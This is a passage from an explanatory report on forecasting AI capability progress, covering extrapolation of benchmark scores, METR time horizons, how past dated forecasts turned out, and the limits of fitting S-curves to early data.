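Pimpale and colleagues compared six ways of forecasting the best score on a benchmark, using 38 models and six benchmarks, including GPQA and the hardest level of MATH. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, then tested each method on the second, third and fourth groups, each time fitting it to all the earlier groups. The table gives the typical error in percentage points (the root mean square error, which gives large misses extra weight).

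| Starting from | Straight to the score | Through Chatbot Arena rating | Through principal component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

When forecasting from the release date, estimating a model's ability first cut the error by about a quarter to a third. Using compute didn't help much, and with Chatbot Arena ratings, forecasts from compute were much less accurate than forecasts from the release date. The release date may be a better guide because it reflects improvements in algorithms as well as growth in compute. But there were few record-setting models to test on, so the ranking of the six methods could easily change with more data.

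These forecasts were also short-range. Some test periods lasted only two months, and Pimpale and colleagues say they have little evidence about longer ones.

An 8-point error in the score means a larger error in the date when the score is rising more slowly. On a benchmark that takes two years to go from 10% to 90%, the score rises by about 55 points a year at the midpoint, so 8 points is less than two months of progress. At 90%, the score is rising by only about 20 points a year, so the same error corresponds to five months.

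#### The SWE-bench forecast

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues also published forecasts of what AI agents could do by January 2026. They based the forecasts on models' release dates and Chatbot Arena ratings, which are public for almost all leading models. They predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would be 87% in January 2026 and reach 90% around March 2026. The 95% interval for reaching 90% ran from October 2025 to September 2027.

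The best score was still 80.9% in February 2026, so the January forecast was at least 6 points too high. Models passed 90% by June, within about three months of the central date. This is a good result for a forecast made a year ahead. A forecast that assumed no progress beyond the 62.2% Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reached with a specialised set-up would have been almost 19 points too low for January.

Some of the success was probably luck, since a single new generation of models took the score past 90%, and the forecast did not allow for contamination. Pimpale and colleagues had expected their forecasts to be too cautious, because they fitted their curves mostly to models from before o1, but their forecast of the January score was too high.

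They also forecast scores for models in a simple set-up that gave every model the same few tools. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% this way, roughly half its best result elsewhere. For this set-up they predicted 54% in January 2026 and 90% only in January 2028. The choice of software around the model therefore moved the forecast by almost two years, much more than the error in the date.

Their intervals for the other two benchmarks were wider. For Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, their central forecast for reaching a score of 90% was December 2026, with a range from April 2026 to April 2029. On RE-Bench, which tests AI research engineering, they expected models to match experts around the same month, with a range from August 2025 to May 2033. Both ranges extend much further after the central date than before it, as in the price forecasts.

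### Does ability rise steadily enough to extrapolate?

Ho and colleagues tested their method by forecasting the year after September 2024 from earlier data. They fitted a straight line to the leading models' capabilities, and its predictions were slightly too low. They chose that date as a hard test because reasoning models arrived just after it, and every model that later set a record was a reasoning model.

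They also looked for the point at which the trend changed most, and found it in spring 2024, when the pace rose from 0.35 units a year to 0.69. A forecaster who expected the old pace to continue would have predicted that a one-unit gain would take 2.8 years, but at the new pace it took less than a year and a half. The test was not strong evidence of a speed-up, because it gave false alarms 38% of the time on simulated data with no acceleration, and the real change fell just short of the doubling they were looking for.

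A later study, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), gives better evidence. It compared eight curves on four measures of ability: the ECI, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. The curves were a straight line, a line with one bend, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and several accelerating curves, including a hyperbola, which goes to infinity at a finite date.

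Epoch AI tested the curves with expanding windows. It fitted each curve to the data up to a past date, measured how far the curve missed the later results, then added one more observation and repeated the process. The first windows ended between January 2024 and January 2025, depending on the measure. The researchers measured errors for the next release and for periods of 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. They had decided in advance to rank the curves by their six-month errors, so they couldn't pick the period that suited a favoured curve.

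Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted these three best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best.

The conclusions held when Epoch AI prepared the data in four different ways, such as using every major release instead of only the record-setters. But several accelerating curves did almost as well as the separate lines, so the study does not establish exactly how fast progress was. Six months is also too short to tell many of these curves apart, and they would give very different dates for a benchmark three years from completion.

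The separate lines also benefit from hindsight. A forecaster in June 2024, when the first ECI window ended, couldn't have fitted a line to reasoning models because there weren't any. The result supports using the newer trend now, but the next change in trend may be as hard to predict as this one was.

The acceleration may not extend to every benchmark either. The three measures that sped up consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can train models by rewarding correct ones. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a situation developers have not focused on. It also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test for acceleration might have missed it. For a benchmark of work that people have to judge, such as the Remote Labor Index, we don't know whether to expect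 acceleration.

### A live example: the Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index counts a project as completed if at least two of three human evaluators find the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. The best score was 2.5% on 30 October 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026.

The score rose 38.8 points in 375 days, from 2.5% to 41.3%. At that rate, the remaining 48.7 points would take another 471 days, and the score would reach 90% in late February 2028. In log-odds, the same scores rise from −3.66 to −0.35. A straight line through those values would reach +2.20, which corresponds to 90%, in late August 2027, six months earlier.

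Neither date is a forecast of when AI will be able to do 90% of remote work. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that involves working in a team or talking to the client.

#### What the scores in between show

As with the made-up benchmark earlier, a line on either scale fits two scores perfectly, so a forecaster needs at least one more score to tell which scale fits better or how irregular progress is.

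Import AI (2026), a newsletter, reported a July score of 16.1% for Claude Fable 5. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) explains that evaluators had scored only 218 of the 240 projects because US export controls interrupted the work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now gives 15.8%, which corresponds to 38 of all 240 projects.

A forecaster in early July could have drawn both lines through the scores of 2.5% and 15.8%. The table compares the forecasts from these lines with what happened next.

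| | Raw scores | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| July forecast for 9 November 2026 | 22% | 34% |
| Actual score | 41.3% | 41.3% |
| July forecast of 90% | April 2030 | November 2027 |
| November forecast of 90% | February 2028 | August 2027 |

Both forecasts were too low, log-odds by 7 points and raw scores by 19. Four more months of data moved the completion date forecast from raw scores by more than two years, and the date from log-odds by about two months. This is a reason to prefer log-odds for this benchmark, although it is a single test over four months. It is unsurprising that the raw-score forecast fell behind, because both lines started near the bottom of an S-curve, where raw scores usually speed up. The harder test comes above 50%, where a log-odds line slows down but a raw-score line keeps rising at the same rate.

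#### Why the dates are still uncertain

The score of 2.5% represents six completed projects, and another run might have completed four or eight. That range changes the log-odds date by only about two months, from late July 2027 when starting from four projects to late September when starting from eight.

Changes in the test set-up could matter more. By July, the Center for AI Safety was running models in the developers' own coding software, with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours for each project and a second agent that criticised the work until it improved. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 for each project and the other models had $50. At launch, GPT-5 had completed four projects with one set-up and two with another. If the new set-up gave a one-time doubling of the odds of success, the models themselves improved more slowly than the line suggests, and the log-odds date moves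 from August to November 2027.

The forecast also depends heavily on one model's score. Anthropic's results give about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Drawing the log-odds line to 21% instead of 41.3% puts completion in May 2028. The record score tends to rise in jumps, so a forecast made on the day of a new record will usually overstate the average pace, and a forecast made just before a new record will usually understate it.

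How fast the score can rise depends on how much the remaining projects vary in difficulty for models. The time the projects took people doesn't show this. It ranges from a few hours or less to more than 100, with a median of 11.5, but the Center for AI Safety found that models were no less successful on projects that had taken people longer. Models can finish some digital art and programming work in minutes that would take a person hours, but they still can't do some jobs that people do quickly, such as transcribing music.

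The highest attainable score is also unknown. Evaluators agree with one another about 94% of the time, so a few good deliverables may fail because evaluators disagree about their quality, and a score of 90% could be closer to the maximum than it looks.

#### What the next scores would show

If no new information arrives and both lines continue from November 2026, they soon separate.

| Date | Straight line on raw scores | Straight line on log-odds |
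|---|---|---|
| February 2027 | 51% | 61% |
| May 2027 | 60% | 78% |
| August 2027 | 70% | 89% |
| November 2027 | 79% | 95% |

By May 2027 the two forecasts would differ by 18 points, or about 43 projects, which is too large a gap for a lucky run to explain. A best score near 78% would support the log-odds line, and one well above it would suggest that progress had sped up. A score near 60% could mean that raw scores were the better scale, that progress on log-odds had slowed, or that no developer had released a stronger model recently. Two or three later scores would help distinguish these explanations, especially if several developers' models stopped improving at about the same score.

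The comparison works only if the conditions stay the same. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge to replace its human evaluators and adjusted it until it matched their verdicts on older models. But it scored newer models far too high, giving GPT-5.5 17.9% when the human evaluators gave it 6.3%, and Opus 4.8 18.8% when they gave it 8.3%. Switching to that judge would have looked like months of progress even if the models had not changed.

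## How have dated forecasts of AI progress turned out?

Forecasts published in advance avoid the hindsight that can bias a hindcast, and enough of their target dates have passed to show how large the errors were. Most underestimated the pace of progress, especially in mathematics, but several well-known ones overestimated it.

### METR's time horizon

Forecasters have relied heavily on the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. The human working time is a measure of the task's difficulty, not of how long the model works on it.

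METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. The suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For 29% of them METR has no usable human times and relies on an expert's estimate. The AI model then attempts each task, usually six times, and METR fits the curve

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*,

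where *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* the human time, α a number for the model's ability, and β a number for how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The chance is 50% when the right-hand side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). An 80% chance needs a right-hand side of 1.39, which gives a horizon of 2^((α − 1.39)/β). With *t* in minutes, a model with α = 3 and β = 0.6 has a 50% horizon of 32 minutes and an 80% horizon of about six and a half.

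A two-hour horizon means an even chance of success across two-hour tasks as a group, not on each one. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In March 2025, METR reported that the time horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential fitted this history much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. Unlike a benchmark score, which stops at 100%, the time horizon has no upper limit, so a forecaster must choose a task length to count as complete before calculating the fraction completed.

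The seven-month trend soon proved too slow. GPT-5 came out in August 2025. Three and a half months later, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours 49 minutes. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5's level would have given about 3 hours 14 minutes by then, and would not have reached 4 hours 49 minutes until March 2026. Two models are weak evidence of a faster trend, but Epoch AI's comparison of curve shapes also found that this measure had accelerated.

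METR's task suite can saturate like any other benchmark, even if models' time horizons keep rising, and by 2026 its tasks were becoming too short for the best models. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Few of the tasks are that long, and the longest take people about 30 hours, so it is hard to find the length at which a very capable model fails half the time.

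### What a doubling is worth

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on the results of 26 models. They replaced the formula's log₂ *t* term, where *t* is human time, with a curve that could rise at different rates but never fall. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, and elsewhere it rose by roughly the same amount with each doubling. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

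This matters for extrapolation because the doubling time depends on two things. If models' ability grows by *a* units a year and each doubling of task length adds *d* units of difficulty, the horizon doubles every

*d*/*a* years.

Suppose ability grows steadily by 2 units a year. Where doubling a task's length adds 1 unit of difficulty, the horizon doubles every six months. Where it adds only 0.25 units, the horizon doubles every six or seven weeks, and where it adds 2, every year. If difficulty rises faster for longer tasks, a forecaster who measured the doubling time where it rises slowly would expect AI to complete those tasks much earlier than it will.

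The flat stretch has little effect on forecasts made from recent models, because it mainly affects models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, from around the time of GPT-4. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability without converting it to hours. After rescaling, these values almost exactly matched METR's published horizons, so the steady exponential may describe ability better than task length. They do not dispute the exponential trend.

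Forecasts of very long horizons are more exposed to error because nobody has tested models on enough tasks longer than a day to know how quickly difficulty rises there. The curve could be flat or steep again. The new curve predicted held-out results better than the straight one on all 12 scoring measures that Nguyen and Fithian tried, but it can't show what happens beyond the longest task.

### Forecasts that 2026 overtook

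On 14 January 2026, the forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra published predictions for the year on Planned Obsolescence. Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon METR would report by the end of December was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of around 40. If the time horizon doubled every seven months from Opus 4.5's level, it would reach just under 18 hours, but Cotra forecast a higher figure because recent progress might have been faster than that.

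By early March, Cotra, who now works at METR, considered the 24-hour forecast much too conservative. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. Planned Obsolescence (2026) revised the guess to over 100 hours by the end of the year. The forecast horizon rose more than fourfold, but the assumed doubling time only halved, from about six months to three.

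The new measurement alone didn't justify the revision, because its 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours included the roughly 6 hours that the old seven-month trend predicted for that date. Cotra relied more on other evidence. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and AI agents had written a browser and a C compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months.

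We may never know clearly whether either forecast was right, because METR would need new, longer tasks to tell 24 hours from 100. Cotra also doubts that the measure makes sense at that length. People can split a month-long software project into pieces and work on them in parallel, so an AI that reliably does 80-hour tasks might be able to handle projects of almost any size.

Cotra's January post also listed ten specific feats. Cotra gave five of them about an 80% chance of happening by the end of 2026, and the five harder ones about a 20% chance. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives their status as of 13 August.

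| Area | 80% forecast | Status | 20% forecast | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute story | Close | Make a festival-quality short film | Not done |
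| Game design | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent long text game | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Done in spirit |

If the probabilities were right, AI should achieve about five of the ten milestones by the end of the year. At an even pace, it would have achieved three by mid-August, but the count was about four. Cotra estimates that milestones arrived 30–50% faster than predicted. However, the count depends on some generous judgements, and two AI models did much of the checking. Cotra also notes that feats that are easy to specify tend to be easier for AI.

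A large panel made a similar mistake about the time horizon. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) and members of the public for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a round that ran from 20 April to 11 May, when the record 80% horizon was an hour and a half. The median forecasts for the longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public.

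On 8 May, METR estimated Mythos Preview's 80% time horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes. This exceeded the public's median forecast and was within half an hour of the other two medians, with more than seven months left in the forecast period.

The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 effectively extended the old trend, since getting there from 1.5 hours takes a doubling about every seven months. But they didn't expect an 80% horizon of eight hours until 2030, while a seven-month doubling from Mythos Preview's level would reach it in early 2027. Their two forecasts imply that progress will slow to a doubling every two and a half to three years after 2026. Superforecasters expected eight hours in 2028, and the public in 2037.

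### Forecasts from 2021 and 2022

Older forecasts had missed by more. In August 2021, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which paid forecasters predicted benchmark scores for June 2022. Their median forecast for MATH, the set of school competition problems, was 12.7%, and the best score was 50.3%. On MMLU they predicted 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. They slightly overestimated how well models would recognise images altered to fool them, predicting 70.4% when the result was 66.6%.

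The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament followed between June and October 2022, with 169 superforecasters and experts on various global risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* analyses the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Four were about AI scores, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

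| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score (questions on long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If the four outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' forecasts would have implied about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' about 1 in 500. But faster AI progress makes each outcome more likely, so they weren't independent, and the result is closer to one big forecasting error than to four separate ones.

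The forecasters were too optimistic about some technologies other than AI. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50–4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times more than the machines actually did. Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate.

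On average, individual forecasters did not beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but even that didn't clearly beat extending the trend. Many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, where simple rules do well, so the results support extrapolation less strongly than they seem to. They don't show that extending a trend would have predicted the Olympiad gold.

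Participants' accuracy on the tournament's resolved questions had almost no correlation with the risks they expected by 2100, so the results also cannot be used to decide whose long-range views to trust.

Expert forecasts of AI progress in mathematics were still far too slow in December 2024. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) describes a survey from that month in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and making new discoveries.

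### Closer forecasts for 2025

Forecasters did much better in a survey that AI Digest, a group that explains AI trends, opened in late 2024. In it, 421 people predicted benchmark scores for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the results.

| Benchmark | Best score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
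| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecast was nearly exact on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. The survey's timing helped, because OpenAI announced o3 while it was open, raising the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% and the best SWE-bench Verified score to almost 72%. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, about two-thirds of participants answered after that, so most started from much higher scores than those in the table.

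The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high. Some participants had reasoned that benchmarks saturate quickly once scores reach the steep part of an S-curve, and others overestimated how quickly developers would improve on a test they cared about. Some people underestimated Cybench because they didn't extrapolate its past scores, or because they thought developers would avoid publicising a model's hacking skills.

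Cotra answered a week before the o3 announcement and finished third, despite overestimating progress on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath. Two staff members of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts rapid AI progress, finished 16th and 41st. Their worst forecasts were for RE-Bench, where they overestimated progress. A colleague of theirs finished 10th and overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified.

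These participants were not typical, since most had found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter and posts, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their larger errors were about revenue and public opinion rather than benchmarks. They predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would end the year with combined annualised revenue (December's revenue times 12) of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

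Todd concludes that almost everyone underestimated AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026, except the leaders of AI companies, who were usually somewhat too optimistic. Todd thinks it would have worked well to assume that whatever these leaders predicted within six months would take six to 18 months. This assessment is less favorable to forecasters than the AI Digest results, mainly because it covers 2026 and includes less optimistic groups.

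In August 2025, Todd forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Part of this miss comes from Epoch AI's June correction of faulty problems. Todd also blames himself for assuming a pace halfway between the old trend and the faster one since 2024, and for thinking in percentage points, which made a rise from 2% to 4% look trivial. In log-odds, that rise is almost as large as one from 10% to 20%, and more than three times as large as one from 10% to 12%.

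The State of AI Report, an investor's annual review, has graded 69 of its own forecasts from 2018 to 2025, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. This record is hard to interpret without stated probabilities, because forecasters can get more hits by choosing safer predictions.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that AI Futures Project published in April 2025, described month by month how AI might automate its own development and then far exceed human ability. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) finds that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted. At that rate, a year of progress in the scenario would take about a year and a half.

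The scenario's forecast of how much AI would speed up programmers was one of the worst misses. When the authors wrote it, they overestimated how much AI was already helping. A METR study then found that AI had slowed experienced programmers down in early 2025. AI Futures Project says AI's effect at the end of 2025 was about what the authors had thought it was at the beginning of the year, so the error was largely in their estimate of the starting point. It also says nobody has good measurements of this effect.

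By October 2026, Todd estimated that overall progress was at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Revenue was ahead of the scenario, in which the largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year at that point.

However, the lag is far larger on the time horizon. At the scenario's pace, the 80% horizon on programming tasks would reach about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. Mythos Preview's horizon was about three hours in May, and horizons would have to double every six weeks to reach that level. Because the scenario's curve accelerates, a delay of some months leaves the actual level far below the predicted one, and expressing progress as a single percentage of the scenario's pace hides this gap.

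Todd describes AI 2027 as the sequence of events its authors thought most likely, which came earlier than their median dates. So if the events happen somewhat later than in the scenario, that doesn't show that the median dates were too early.

### ForecastBench and the date of parity

ForecastBench tests how well AI systems predict real events, and its organisers published a linear extrapolation with a date and an interval. The benchmark uses the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Perfect forecasts score 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The organisers adjust the scores for question difficulty because forecasters answer different questions.

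In *How well can large language models predict the future?* (October 2025), Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported that superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, where lower is better. Leading models were improving by about 0.016 a year. At that rate, they would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The forecaster Nate Silver had recently guessed that this would take 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen had guessed one to two.

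Applying the linear rule to just two models gives an earlier date. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 0.131, which was 0.050 away from the superforecasters' score. GPT-4.5 closed 0.030 of that gap, or 60%, in nearly two years. At that pace, closing the whole gap would take a little over three years, which puts parity in mid-2026.

Bastani and colleagues also extrapolated the two halves of the benchmark separately. The projected date was June 2026 for dataset questions, which a program generates from sources such as economic statistics, and March 2026 for market questions, which come from forecasting platforms. Although the overall score is the average of the two, its projected date was later than both, probably because different models led on the two halves.

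In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported likely parity about four months before the forecast's central date and well within its interval. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, showed no statistically significant difference from the superforecasters (p = 0.41). Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind also showed no significant difference, though their p-values were lower, at 0.14 to 0.16.

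The extrapolation was much more accurate than the expert panel. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) gives the panel's median forecasts from February 2026 for when AI would beat the superforecasters' score. The median was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. But beating a score is harder than being statistically indistinguishable from it, and the institute says the results fit parity better than a clear AI lead.

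The forecast's success also depends on two changes since October. The trend was based mostly on models that answered a basic prompt and couldn't look up news. Cassi's system searches for current information and combines several models, so better tools may have brought the date forward. The definition of parity was also looser in July. The original forecast was for when the models' trend line would reach the superforecasters' score, but a system could pass the July test because the data were too noisy to show a difference between it and the superforecasters.

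#### The dispute over the human score

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* (2026) that the human score is out of date. It points out that the superforecasters answered in a single round in July 2024, mostly alone and with little chance to update. They normally work in teams and revise their forecasts, and teams did better in earlier experiments. The institute acknowledges that comparisons with the 2024 round become less reliable over time, and it planned a new round for autumn 2026.

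Good Judgment also objects that AI systems may be copying market prices, since many of them receive the current price for each market question. Bastani and colleagues had already found that GPT-4.5's answers correlated with those prices at 0.994, and that 26 of its 122 answers matched them exactly. An extrapolation from scores like these partly measures how well models copy.

In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) used 423,396 forecasts to compare each entrant with the market price it had seen. Of 527 entrants, including the superforecasters, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better after a correction for multiple tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Each beat the price when tested without that correction, and Cassi's estimated lead over the price was slightly larger (0.022 against 0.017 on the Brier scale). These results are consistent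 with parity between the two, since both could be slightly better than the market.

Ordinary models forecast much better on market questions when they are given the market price. On ForecastBench's published index, where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100, the organisers' own models scored 51.5 on these questions without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price itself as the forecast would have scored 70.9.

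Dominus also found that the superforecasters' index on market questions fell by 4.7 points in four months, although their forecasts hadn't changed. The index is

100 × (1 − √(*A* + *C*)),

where *A* is a forecaster's average Brier score minus the market's on the same questions, and *C* is the market's average score on all questions. The superforecasters' *A* stayed at −0.0173, but *C* rose by more than a third as harder questions resolved. Anyone who drew a trend through the published index and used an earlier human score as the finish line would have got the date wrong. The difference in *A* avoids this problem.

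#### A second contest

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a similar contest with a fresh human baseline each time. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI bots by 0.26 points a question, a difference that is not statistically significant (p = 0.935). This supports the claim of near-parity without relying on answers from 2024, although four of the professionals beat every individual bot. The professionals' lead was only 1.25 points in spring 2026, although Good Judgment wrote in July that they had won every one of these contests by a large margin.

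The earlier Metaculus results would have produced a very different forecast. The professionals led the bots by 11.3 points in the third quarter of 2024, then by 8.9, 17.7 and 20.0 in the next three quarters. A straight line fitted to those four results widens the gap by 3.5 points a quarter, so in mid-2025 the linear method would have predicted that bots would never catch up, yet they nearly had less than a year later. Each contest used new questions and different bots, which makes the scores noisy, and four contests were too few to show even the direction of the trend.

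## Can an S-curve fitted to early data show where progress will stop?

Most of the forecasts so far had a known upper limit, because no benchmark score can pass 100%. METR's time horizon and many other measures of progress have no such limit. Some forecasters have therefore estimated the ceiling by fitting an S-curve to progress so far and reading off the level where it flattens. This can work once growth has clearly slowed, but before the inflection point, while growth is still speeding up, the fitted ceiling is close to a guess.

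### Why early data leave the ceiling open

The most common S-curve is the logistic,

*y* = *L* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀))),

where *y* is the level at time *t*, *L* the ceiling, *k* the early growth rate and *t*₀ the inflection point, when *y* is half of *L*. Long before *t*₀, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than 1, so the curve is nearly

*y* ≈ *L* e^(−*kt*₀) e^(*kt*).

This is ordinary exponential growth. Early data can determine *k* and the product *L*e^(−*kt*₀), but many pairs of *L* and *t*₀ give the same product. Doubling *L* leaves the early curve unchanged if *t*₀ moves later by ln 2/*k*, the time the quantity takes to double early on. A ceiling twice as high therefore postpones the inflection point by only one doubling time.

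Suppose models' time horizon starts at one minute and doubles every six months. The table compares a ceiling of 1,000 minutes, about 17 hours, with one of 10,000 minutes, about a month of full-time work.

| Year | Horizon with the lower ceiling (minutes) | Horizon with the higher ceiling (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 15.7 | 16.0 |
| 3 | 60 | 64 |
| 4 | 204 | 250 |
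| 5 | 506 | 929 |
| 6 | 804 | 2,906 |
| 7 | 942 | 6,210 |

After three years the two curves differ by about 6%, although one ceiling is ten times the other. Real measurements are much less precise than that. The interval Cotra gives for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. With an interval that wide, a forecaster couldn't tell the curves apart even in year five, when the lower one has passed its inflection point.

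How much of the curve is enough? Let *E* be the level that the early exponential would have reached by now. For a logistic curve,

*y*/*L* = 1 − *y*/*E*,

so the fraction complete equals the shortfall below the exponential. A process that is 5% complete has fallen only 5% behind, and an ordinary measurement error can hide that or double it. The next table shows what happens to the estimated ceiling when the latest value is off by 10%. It assumes that the forecaster knows the early growth exactly and judges the shortfall from that one value.

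| Fraction complete | Estimated ceiling if the value is 10% too low | Estimated ceiling if it is 10% too high |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3 times the true one | No ceiling |
| 10% | 0.5 times | 11 times |
| 20% | 0.6 times | 1.8 times |
| 50% | 0.8 times | 1.2 times |
| 80% | 0.9 times | 1.1 times |

In the largest study of these errors, Alain Debecker and the physicist Theodore Modis generated artificial data along known S-curves, added random errors, and checked how well some 35,000 fits recovered the original curves. Their rule of thumb, from *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Modis 1994), gives a similar figure for the halfway point. If the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the error in the ceiling will be under 20%, with 90% confidence. *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis 2007) puts the confidence at 95%.

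The rule is hard to use because a forecaster can't know that the data cover half of the curve without knowing the ceiling. The artificial data also came from true logistic curves, so the 20% accounts for noise but not for the possibility that real progress follows a different curve.

Uncertainty about the ceiling grows quickly as the data covers less of the curve. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) fitted a logistic curve to simulated data from the early and middle stages of growth and found an extremely wide range of plausible ceilings. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a large review of the field, some researchers don't trust any estimate of the ceiling made before the curve's midpoint.

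Real processes may not be logistic. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) describes an S-curve that grows exactly exponentially up to half its ceiling and then begins to slow. Even unlimited, perfect data from the first half would contain no information about where it stops. The paper also simulates two epidemics that spread through groups with different immunity and incubation periods. The case counts match for 18 days and then diverge sharply. A logistic curve fitted on day 18 would give a ceiling, perhaps with a narrow margin of error, but the margin would be narrow because the fit assumes a logistic shape.

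### Why fitted ceilings tend to be too low

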